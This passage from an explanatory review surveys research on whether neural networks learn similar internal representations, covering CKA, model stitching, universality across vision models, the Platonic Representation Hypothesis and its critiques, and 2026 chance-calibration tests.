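The larger networks were also more accurate. A 14-layer network classified 92.0 percent of test images correctly at standard width and 96.0 percent at ten times that width. So more accurate networks can agree less between seeds, at least in the layers that form the block.

CKA between blocks is low because it depends mostly on one principal component in each block. This component accounts for most of the variance, and the layers pass it on almost unchanged. If the dominant components of two networks don't line up, CKA is low however well the other directions agree. Work that Davari and colleagues cite traced such components to a few dominant images, so the networks may still arrange most images similarly.

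The block structure depends on the size of the network relative to the training set. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on fewer images, it appeared in narrower networks too. Approximation error cannot be the cause, because it doesn't depend on the number of training examples. A more plausible explanation is that a large network can fit a small training set in many ways, so chance has more influence on which one it learns.

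This may also be why the two papers disagree about width. Kornblith's networks may have been too shallow, or too small for their training set, to form a block. They also had no residual connections (the defining feature of a ResNet), but Nguyen and colleagues found blocks in networks without those connections too.

Neither result isolates the effect of the model class, because the networks in each pair also differ by chance. One of Nguyen's experiments comes closer by averaging over many seeds, comparing 100 networks of 62 layers with 100 networks of 14 layers and twice the width. The two groups had the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they differed in which images they tended to get right, by much more than two groups of 62-layer networks did.

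Because the data were the same and the results were averaged over seeds, the remaining difference comes from the architecture. The cause may be approximation error, or training may select different solutions in two model classes that could both fit the data. The effect on whole categories was small. In a similar comparison on ImageNet, wide networks correctly classified 74.9 percent of images of structures and geological formations, compared with 74.6 percent for deep networks. Deep networks did better on consumer goods, with 72.4 percent compared with 72.1 percent.

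### Joining one network to another

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced model stitching, which joins parts of two image networks through a layer of linear filters. They found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places worked with the later layers of AlexNet.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) used stitching to choose between two extreme possibilities. Successful networks might all have roughly the same internal representations (the "Anna Karenina" scenario), or each might have its own, incompatible with the others' (the "snowflakes" scenario). The paper's measure, the stitching penalty, is the error of the combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers.

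On CIFAR-10, joining two networks that differed only in their random seeds lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they were joined at. This held for several ResNets, a plain convolutional network and a Transformer. Networks trained on separate sets of images could also be joined with little loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, joining a network trained on labels to networks that had learned their representations without labels lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points.

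CKA between a network trained with labels on CIFAR-10 and one trained without labels ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is the better measure because the joining layer can discard activations that are irrelevant to the task, including the kind of noise that lowers CKA.

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score cannot do. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000, and layers from later in training improved a network from an earlier stage.

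These changes roughly correspond to the three sources of error. A wider network has a smaller approximation error, more images reduce estimation error, and longer training reduces optimization error. In each case, the better representation stayed compatible with the worse one. Because the wide network's layers worked in the narrow one, the result suggests that approximation error had not led the two networks to unrelated solutions. That conclusion holds only if a successful join means that the two networks represent similar information.

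### When stitched networks encode different information

Bansal and colleagues knew that the joining layer might itself compensate for differences between the networks' representations. As a control, they replaced the early layers with those of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially when the join was late in the network. This shows that the joining layer can't make every representation usable, but it might still make very different trained representations usable.

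In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a joining layer to feed activations from a late layer of one small ResNet into a much earlier layer of another. Accuracy stayed high, even though layers so far apart should do different jobs. They suggest that the joining layer found activations that led to the right answer but differed from those the receiving layer normally gets. If so, high accuracy after stitching doesn't by itself show that two layers have similar representations.

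This can happen because researchers usually train the joining layer on the task itself. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts this method, task loss matching, with direct matching, which fits the joining layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activations.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) produced much stronger counterexamples in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and joined networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data to image classifiers trained on ImageNet or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Stitching also worked with random noise, provided the noise was clustered.

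Noise clustered by class could pass the test. Suppose a representation consists of ten tight clusters, one for each digit, whose centres do not all lie in a flat space of fewer than nine dimensions. A linear map plus a constant can send these centres to any ten points, so it can send each cluster to activations that the receiving network classifies as the right digit. The clusters need to contain information only about each example's class, not about strokes or shapes.

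Trained classifiers also tend to group images by class in their late layers, so successful stitching there may show little more than that both networks can tell the classes apart. This argument applies less to early layers, which do not yet separate the classes well, but the untrained control also had a smaller penalty there. Bansal's results still show that the networks' layers are compatible. They are weaker evidence that the networks learn the same representations, because compatible networks may rely on different information.

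*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to ignoring which changes in the input each network doesn't respond to. Suppose all the bananas in a dataset are yellow and all the cucumbers are green. One network could classify them by colour and another by shape, and stitching would work on ordinary images even though the two networks would classify a green banana differently. The paper proposes also checking compatibility in the backward direction, by examining which inputs lead to the activations at the join.

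### What 162 vision models have in common

A single similarity score cannot show whether two networks' representations match slightly in every respect or completely in some respects. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, distinguished these possibilities by breaking each network's representation into parts. They used 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

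For each model, they computed how similar every pair of photographs was in the last hidden layer. They then gave each photograph 50 non-negative numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two photographs' numbers approximated their similarity. Each of the 50 dimensions is a list of scores for the same photographs. For example, one dimension might have high scores for animals and another for red objects.

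Because the lists cover the same photographs, researchers can compare them directly across models. For every two models, Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions one to one and measured how closely each pair agreed. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models. The score is adjusted so that 0 is the level expected by chance and values near 1 mean the dimension recurs consistently.

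The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, which is the practical maximum, so the most universal dimensions reached only about 64 percent of it. In 80 percent of the models, at least one dimension ranked in the top quarter of all 8,100 for universality and at least one in the bottom quarter.

People looked at the highest-scoring photographs for each dimension in a sample of 1,059. They could find no common theme for 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 percent reflected a kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a visual similarity. But removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstructed similarities within each model about as much as removing a dimension specific to a few models.

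The paper then tested which factors might explain why some models have more universal dimensions than others. In the table, the effect size estimates the share of variance between models that each factor explains.

| Factor | Models compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers of four types | No significant difference (effect size 0.07) |
| Visual task | 23 ResNets with the same design and images | Clear difference (effect size 0.60) |
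| Method of learning without labels | 10 ResNets | Difference not significant (p = 0.065) |
| Use of captions in training | 9 Transformers | Difference not significant (effect size 0.38) |
| ImageNet with about 1,000 or 21,000 classes | 12 models, matched by architecture | No significant difference |
| Dataset of images and captions | 7 Transformers with the same design | Less variation than in random groups of seven |
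| Number of parameters | 162 models | Correlation 0.08 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 models | Correlation −0.04 |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. Their results for size and accuracy support this well, and are evidence against the idea that models in general agree more as they get larger or more accurate. Their results for training objectives support it less well, because with nine or ten models even a large effect can fail to reach significance. The visual task also had a strong effect. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the largest number of universal dimensions, and networks trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the smallest.

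Among four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects reached 0.102 to 0.106. The results fit a pattern in which narrow tasks or narrow data reduce universality, but switching between broad datasets makes little difference.

The architecture test also does not rule out effects of the model class. It compares how well each group agrees, on average, with the whole collection. If each class had its own best approximation, we would expect two Transformers to share more with each other than either shares with a convolutional network, but the test does not examine this.

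Mahner and colleagues suggest that certain dimensions recur because they reflect the visual world. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the part of a macaque's brain that recognizes objects (correlation 0.74) and human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Training models further to match human judgements of similarity raised universality in eight out of nine cases. But the researchers concede that most of their models are suited to tasks people find useful. The models' agreement could therefore come partly from the categories people care about.

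### Shared data and shared tasks

The 162 models already existed, so their data, tasks and designs varied together, and matching could only partly separate these factors. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained new pairs of networks for *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* and controlled what the networks in each pair had in common. Paired networks always had the same architecture, so the differences the researchers measured come from data, task or chance.

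They first varied the share of training examples that two networks had in common, from none to all, while keeping dataset size fixed. As the overlap grew, CKA rose for image classifiers and small language models. It also rose for networks trained to compress and reconstruct images, with a few exceptions.

To vary the task without changing the data, the researchers trained two networks on the same images, each containing a digit and a coloured shape. When the tasks overlapped least, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At intermediate overlap, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest overlap, both learned shape, digit and colour. The similarity between the networks' representations, measured by CKA, rose with the overlap.

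In this design, the tasks became more detailed as they became more alike. The number of classes rose from 8 for one network and 10 for the other at the lowest level to 800 for both at the highest. Networks that must preserve more information about an image may be more similar for that reason alone.

Overlap predicted CKA best when data and task overlap varied together. The mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for task and 0.747 for both. These values don't measure how large the effects were, and the task experiment used different images from the other two. Raising both kinds of overlap didn't always increase similarity. For example, it lowered CKA on images like those in training for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

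### Noise and sample size

Networks can differ a great deal even when their model class contains the true function. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, study a case that can be solved with algebra. The true output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise. Two linear networks, each with one hidden layer, learn this relation from separate samples of n examples. Such a network can compute any weighted sum, so there is no approximation error.

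Training from small starting weights gives each network a hidden layer that represents a single weighted sum of the inputs. The similarity of the two networks then depends on the correlation ρ between their weights. Let S be the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise, and let α = n/d. Assuming that the two samples vary along the same principal directions, the result for large n and d is

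ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

More noise always makes the networks less alike, and more data sometimes does too. For S = 5, the correlation is 0.42 at α = 0.7, falls to 0 at α = 1, and rises to 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.98 at α = 10. The drop occurs where the network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy example exactly. Along each principal direction, the learned weight is the true weight plus an error, which is large if the inputs hardly vary in that direction. At α = 1, the inputs hardly vary in some directions, so the errors are much larger than the true weights, and these errors differ between samples.

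Networks with ReLU units followed a similar pattern in simulations, except that the similarity did not fall to zero. Umar and Laio then trained pairs of identical convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, starting from the same weights. They measured how well closeness between images in one network predicted closeness in the other. Replacing some labels with random ones reduced the similarity, which was again lowest near the point where the networks could just fit all their training examples.

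In the solvable case with more examples than inputs, networks with the same error on new data could have very different levels of similarity, depending on S.

In a further simulation, Umar and Laio trained a ReLU network and a purely linear network on the same data. Both model classes contain the true function, because ReLU units can compute any weighted sum using the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The linear network had the lower error at almost every sample size, but neighbours in the ReLU network's hidden layer predicted neighbours in the linear network's hidden layer better than the reverse. The linear network's representation was therefore less informative despite its lower error, which shows that the choice of model class affected the representation even without misspecification.

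## Vision and language models: the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Image networks might learn similar representations because they all train on photographs, or because people chose the categories they learn. These explanations apply less easily to similarities between a vision model and a language model trained only on text. If the language model arranges captions the way the vision model arranges the matching pictures, an obvious explanation is that the captions and pictures describe the same world.

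In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of MIT proposed that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In the analogy, thesha­dows are training data and the prisoners are neural networks.

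The hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario by adding that the representation successful networks share reflects the process that generates the data. The paper uses experiments to test whether networks become more alike, and a separate mathematical argument to address what they converge on.

### Capable vision models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They tested each model on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark by training a linear classifier on its representations, with at most 10,000 images per task. They counted a task as solved if the model's accuracy reached 80 percent of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10.

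The models that solved the most tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. But the models also differed in architecture and training data. The collection contained 17 Transformers and 61 ResNets, and many of the ResNets had learned from synthetic images. Training on such unusual images could make a network both less capable and less like the others. Mahner and colleagues used a different measure on 162 models and found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy and how widely its dimensions recurred.

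### Pictures and their captions

The better-known experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Huh and colleagues gave the pictures to vision Transformers and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score by comparing each picture's ten nearest pictures in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest captions in the language model.

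Language models that were better at predicting web text aligned more closely with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, had the highest alignment scores, but it had already learned from language. Its scores fell after further training on image classification alone. Vision models trained without text also aligned better with the stronger language models.

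The top score of 0.16 means that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

The result also depends on how it is measured. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers averaged these vectors at each layer. They found no strong alignment when they used only the last token's vector. They also compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score, which gives models with more layers more chances to score high by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the trend with a correction for chance agreement.

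CKA showed only a very weak trend, and larger neighbourhoods gave less conclusive results than small ones. Huh and colleagues reply that it may not matter exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This is a reasonable defence of a local measure, but it limits the finding to which items are close neighbours.

Alignment with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, also rose with language models' scores on tests of common sense and mathematics. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that alignment levels off on reasoning benchmarks in more recent models. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) report an alignment with DINOv2 of 0.154 on the same benchmark for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Their own text model, with 109 million parameters, reached 0.184 after being trained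 to give similar vectors to different texts about the same image, so training objectives and data can evidently matter more than size.

In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Alexei Efros objects to testing the hypothesis on Wikipedia's pictures and captions, which contain very similar information by design. Much of what people see, he argues, is hard to put into words. Isola answers that science looks for what is universal, so cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement. That is a reason to study agreement between models, but it doesn't show how common such agreement is.

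### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues call their first reason for convergence the multitask scaling hypothesis. The more tasks a network must solve, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Each training example also rules out some representations. Experiments on image classifiers by Li, Vu and colleagues fit this idea, since CKA rose as the networks' tasks became more detailed and overlapped more.

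The argument assumes that some available representation does well on all the tasks. A misspecified model class may contain no such representation, in which case the network has to give up accuracy on some tasks to do better on others. Two architectures could give up accuracy on different tasks, and adding tasks might then make their representations less alike.

The capacity hypothesis assumes that a best representation exists for the training objective. A larger model class is more likely to contain that representation, or one close to it. Two small networks may both miss it and learn different representations, while two large networks can both get near it even if their designs differ.

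This is a claim about approximation error. The step functions and line segments fitted to the parabola become more alike as they gain pieces because both get closer to the parabola. In general, if two models' outputs each have a root-mean-square error of at most e, the root-mean-square difference between them is at most 2e, so the outputs converge as e shrinks to zero.

This guarantee applies to outputs, not to how a hidden layer arranges the inputs. A larger model class also doesn't always help, as adding a cubic term to the straight line showed. Chance can also lead networks to different representations, since large networks can fit the same data in many ways, as the block structures reported by Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

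Huh and colleagues try to address this freedom with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that deep networks tend towards simple fits and that larger networks do so more strongly. Part of this tendency comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, but part of it appears without them.

A shared preference for simplicity can also make networks look alike mainly in their easy features, the bias that Lampinen and colleagues described. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity with truth by appealing to the idea that the laws of nature are simple. Even if they are, the function that is simplest for a particular network may not be the simplest description of the world.

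### How images and text could lead to the same kernel

The mathematical argument concerns contrastive learners, networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time (positive pairs) from pairs drawn independently at random (negative pairs). Each network gives every observation a vector and scores a pair by the inner product of its two vectors. The kernel is the table of all these inner products.

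The argument relies on the logarithm that contrastive learning ideally reproduces, known as pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

PMI is positive for events that occur together more often than chance, zero for independent events and negative for events that occur together less often than chance. It has a long history in language research. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) cites work by Church and Hanks from 1990, and a 2014 proof by Levy and Goldberg that word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, would learn PMI if the rank of its score table were not limited.

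Suppose the world contains only two kinds of event, rain and sun, which are equally common. Among pairs of events close together in time, rain followed by rain and sun followed by sun each make up 40 percent, while rain followed by sun and sun followed by rain each make up 10 percent. If the events were independent, each of the four would make up 25 percent. With natural logarithms, the PMI of two matching events is log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and the PMI of rain and sun is log(0.10/0.25) = −0.92.

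An ideal network gives each pair the best possible score, an inner product equal to the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. Positive pairs follow the distribution P(a, b) and negative pairs follow P(a)P(b), so these log odds equal the PMI plus a constant that depends on how many positive pairs the training uses. In the example, one coordinate is enough to produce these scores. If rain is at 0.83 and sun is at −0.83, the inner products are 0.69 for matching events and −0.69 for mixed ones, which are the PMI values plus 0.22.

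Suppose a camera always produces one picture for rain and another for sun, while a diarist always writes "rain" or "sun". The pictures co-occur as often as the words and the events do, so all three have the same PMI. A vision network trained on the pictures and a language network trained on the diary will then have the same kernel apart from the constant, which doesn't affect distances. One network might put rain at 0.83 and the other at −0.83, but both will put the two events 1.67 apart.

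Unlike the capacity hypothesis, this argument covers the arrangement of the inputs. The loss depends directly on the inner products, so the ideal loss determines the arrangement up to rotation or reflection.

### What the derivation assumes

| Assumption | What it requires | How practice differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one observation | Each event has exactly one image and one text, and each of these identifies the event | Captions leave things out, and a scene can have many photographs and captions |
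| A rich enough model class | Some network in the class reproduces the PMI exactly, up to a constant | Networks and their vectors have a fixed size |
| Contrastive training | Both networks learn from pairs that are close together in the same sense | Most language models predict the next token |
| Discrete events | The world is a sequence of distinct events | Many quantities, such as position and brightness, vary continuously |
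| Ideal training | Unlimited data and perfect optimization | Estimation and optimization errors remain |

One-to-one observation matters most, because without it even ideal networks can learn different representations. Suppose the diarist writes the wrong word 10 percent of the time, at random. The PMI between words then falls to 0.32 for matching words and rises to −0.48 for mixed ones. An ideal language network puts rain and sun 1.27 apart, compared with 1.67 in the vision network. More text, more parameters or longer training would not remove this difference. With only two events, the errors only reduce the distance between them, but with many events they could change which events are neighbours.

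Real observations also contain details that belong to only one modality, such as the choice of words in a caption or the camera's viewpoint. Balestriero and LeCun show that, in their model, any dimension a network uses for such details reduces its alignment with the other modality. They call the PMI argument idealized and prove exact agreement for a different type of network under their own conditions.

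The requirement for a rich enough class is also hard to meet. Inner products must obey certain rules (for example, a vector's inner product with itself is never negative), so some PMI tables match no set of vectors, even after a constant is added. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, which requires that different events never occur together more often than chance and that all pairs of different events have nearly the same PMI. With 1,000 equally common events, each paired with itself half the time, the rates at which different events occur together could vary by only about 0.7 percent.

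Such a world would have very little structure to learn. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so suitable vectors may exist in many other worlds. Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and add that networks could converge without representing the PMI exactly.

Limiting the number of coordinates in the vectors makes exact representation harder still. According to *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, the approximation with D coordinates that has the lowest squared error keeps the D strongest patterns of co-occurrence and drops the rest. Image and text networks with the same D could agree exactly on this approximation if nothing else restricted them, but other restrictions, such as their different designs, could lead them to different approximations.

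Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They calculated the pointwise mutual information between the colours of pixels within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, and used it to place the colours in three dimensions. They also made three-dimensional layouts from the distances between 20 colour words in two language models. After rotation and scaling, the layouts from images and text resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. This supports the argument, but colour is a favourable case because it appears in both images and text and similarities between colours are easy to describe.

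### Limits stated in the original paper

Huh and colleagues accept that modalities can contain different information. A description can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and no picture clearly expresses a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the information shared by the inputs and the capacity of each model limit how far alignment can rise. On the project page for *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they give the example of the word "apple", which doesn't indicate whether the fruit is red or green.

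The paper tested this by having a language model summarize very detailed image descriptions at several lengths. Alignment with the vision models was higher for longer descriptions. This fits the idea that missing information limits alignment, although the summaries also differed in style and length.

The hypothesis may also not hold for every field or task. Robotics had no comparable standard representation, and a system for one narrow job might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world. Researchers also tend to build systems that imitate people and to favour designs that suit existing hardware, so networks could become alike partly because their makers have similar aims and equipment.

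### What is the shared structure about?

Several critics accept that networks have similar representations but deny that this supports a Platonic view of reality. *Reality and Practice* points out that a kernel records only how inputs relate to each other and that the derivation ends in a statistic of the data, so nothing in the mathematics requires an ideal reality behind the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper proposes instead that images and language match because human practices connect them, so the shared structure would change as those practices change.

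In the world of rain and sun, swapping the two events leaves every inner product unchanged, so the kernel alone doesn't determine which point represents rain.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that correlation with the world does not solve this problem either, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state is active for photographs of rain and of a lawn sprinkler. It might represent rain and misrepresent the sprinkler as rain, or it might correctly represent "rain or sprinkler". It also correlates with grey skies and wet streets. We can't determine which description is right by finding a second network with the same pattern of activity.

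Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, distinguish five claims about representations: that they share a structure, that this sharing is growing, that the structure is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it captures the fundamental nature of reality. They accept the first and reject the last. Representations can share structure even for things that do not exist. For example, words and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours, such as serpents and monsters. The same water can also feel hot to one hand and cold to the other, so "hot" may describe our experience more than the world.

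The original paper partly anticipates the relational objection. In a footnote, Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" could simply be a label for observations that go together, in which case the joint distribution of these labels is itself the Platonic reality. Defenders of the hypothesis could also adopt structural realism, the view that science discovers structures that exist in nature, and count a match between relations as success. But *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts this view with structural idealism, which regards structures as human constructs imposed on experience, and an idealist can accept the same alignment scores.

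Defenders can appeal to causes to explain what representations are about. Ramidi and Scharp themselves argue that words occur together because people experience the corresponding things together, and that this causal connection helps give words their meaning. Defenders can also appeal to teleosemantics, which holds that a state's content depends on its function. Landau and Keren note that, in Nicholas Shea's version, a state can get its function from learning, without biological evolution. Similarly, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that a language model's outputs can be about the world if they depend on internal states selected for responding to particular conditions in it.

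These answers require evidence about how a network uses its representations, which alignment scores can't provide. To get such evidence, researchers could, for example, alter the part that supposedly represents rain and check whether the network's answers about rain change while its other answers stay the same. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines what a theory based on matching structures would require.

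The dragon example is less damaging if the hypothesis is about whatever process generates the data, since that process includes people who write about and draw dragons. This makes the hypothesis more modest, because the networks would be modelling human writing and pictures as well as the physical world, and their agreement about dragons would come from the human part. Landau and Keren describe a similar weak reading, in which networks converge on a statistical model of what generates their observations, leaving open the ultimate nature of reality.

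In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) instead question whether a single best representation exists. "Umwelt" means the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet but not red, and they argue that a larger brain and more data would not give it human representations. On their view, systems agree to the extent that their senses, data and goals overlap. They add that species, people and networks differ in systematic ways, whereas if all were converging on a single optimum, the only remaining differences would be idiosyncratic errors.

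But systematic differences can arise even when there is a single optimum, as they do among the misspecified fits to the parabola, which all share one target. A better test is whether such differences shrink as the model classes grow. The capacity hypothesis predicts that they will, at least for networks whose objectives have the same best solution. Bosch and colleagues expect some differences to remain because the systems still have different inputs and goals.

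## Tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2026

Some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common, so higher scores for larger models may not be evidence of convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić corrected for this effect and repeated the comparison of Wikipedia pictures with their captions. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, A. Sophia Koepke, Daniil Zverev, Shiry Ginosar and Alexei Efros kept the original nearest-neighbour score but increased the number of items from 1,024 to as many as 15 million.

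### Why unrelated networks score above zero

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products. The entry is zero on average, but its square is about n on average. There are d² entries, so ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of linear CKA, is about nd². In XᵀX, the d entries on the diagonal are each about n and contribute dn² to the sum of squares, while the other entries contribute about nd². The same holds for YᵀY, so

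CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + nd²) = d / (n + d),

which is close to d/n when there are many more inputs than units. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 768 units would score about 0.43, and two layers of 4,096 units about 0.80. Real layers have lower chance levels than this because their units are correlated. Shi and colleagues show that the chance level depends on a layer's effective number of dimensions.

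Wider layers also inflate the score of networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a case where the true CKA is 0.25 with unlimited inputs. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the layers get wider, the measured CKA tends to 1.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a much lower chance level. If two networks are unrelated, each input's two lists of neighbours are random choices of k items from the other n − 1. Each item on one list has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being on the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1), regardless of the width of the layers.

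Depth inflates both scores, because Huh and colleagues reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width add up.

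### Shuffling the captions

The correction, called null calibration, measures the chance level directly. We first find the highest score s over all pairs of layers. We then shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again. After a few hundred shuffles, we sort all the scores, including the real one, and take as the threshold τ the score 95 percent of the way up the list. The calibrated score is

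(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

For example, suppose two small models have a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated score is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. Two larger models might have a CKA of 0.70 but a threshold of 0.62, which gives 0.08/0.38 = 0.21. The larger models therefore have a slightly lower calibrated score despite their higher CKA. Calibration hardly changes a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.015, since 0.145/0.985 is 0.15.

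Shuffling changes which picture goes with which caption but leaves both networks' representations the same, so the threshold accounts for width and depth without a formula. In a test on real vision models with the same 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). On random data, the calibrated scores were close to zero.

The method assumes that any pairing would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. That assumption fails for recordings over time, where neighbouring moments resemble each other. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of electrical brain activity, therefore shifts one whole sequence in time relative to the other instead of shuffling it.

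A score above the threshold also doesn't show that training caused the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had a higher CKA with each other (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). Two untrained networks given the same texts may place texts that share many words close together, and shuffling would not correct for this. The problem is less serious for pictures and captions, because the two networks receive different inputs.

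### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the pictures, captions and model families from the original experiment. For each similarity measure, they correlated the score with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
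| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with extra weight on nearby pairs | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend in the nearest-neighbour score was almost unchanged, while the trends in CKA and Procrustes weakened a great deal. The paper concludes that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. However, a correlation of 0.45 remains, and all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. The results therefore show that width and depth could account for most of the apparent growth in the similarity of the overall arrangements, not that the arrangements are unrelated.

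Exact distances between close neighbours also did not match across models. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs had raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores of about zero. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between neighbour-based scores and CKA scores when they compared language models with video models. In that comparison, small video models limited the alignment however good the language model was.

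They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student. It holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, so that they agree on which inputs are close to each other but not necessarily on the distances. Two networks that arranged all their inputs identically would also have the same neighbourhoods, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not vice versa.

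### Did calibration remove too much?

The version of CKA with a built-in correction lost its trend completely, which is surprising because its chance level is already near zero for any single pair of layers. Width alone does not seem to explain the loss. The search over layers, or the way calibration handles that search, probably contributes.

Shi and colleagues identify a way this could happen. The threshold for the highest score tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a large model has one pair of layers with a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, and another with a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. The highest score is 0.50 and the threshold is about 0.40, so the calibrated score is 0.17. A small model whose only pair has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.10 gets 0.39. Calibration therefore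 ranks the small model higher, even though the large model's best pair is more similar and has the same chance level.

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this problem because every pair of layers has the same chance level. Part of the contrast between the two kinds of measure could therefore come from the procedure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raises another objection. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the contrast. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the smallest total link length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. The similarity remained after calibration and generally rose with the models'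 ability.

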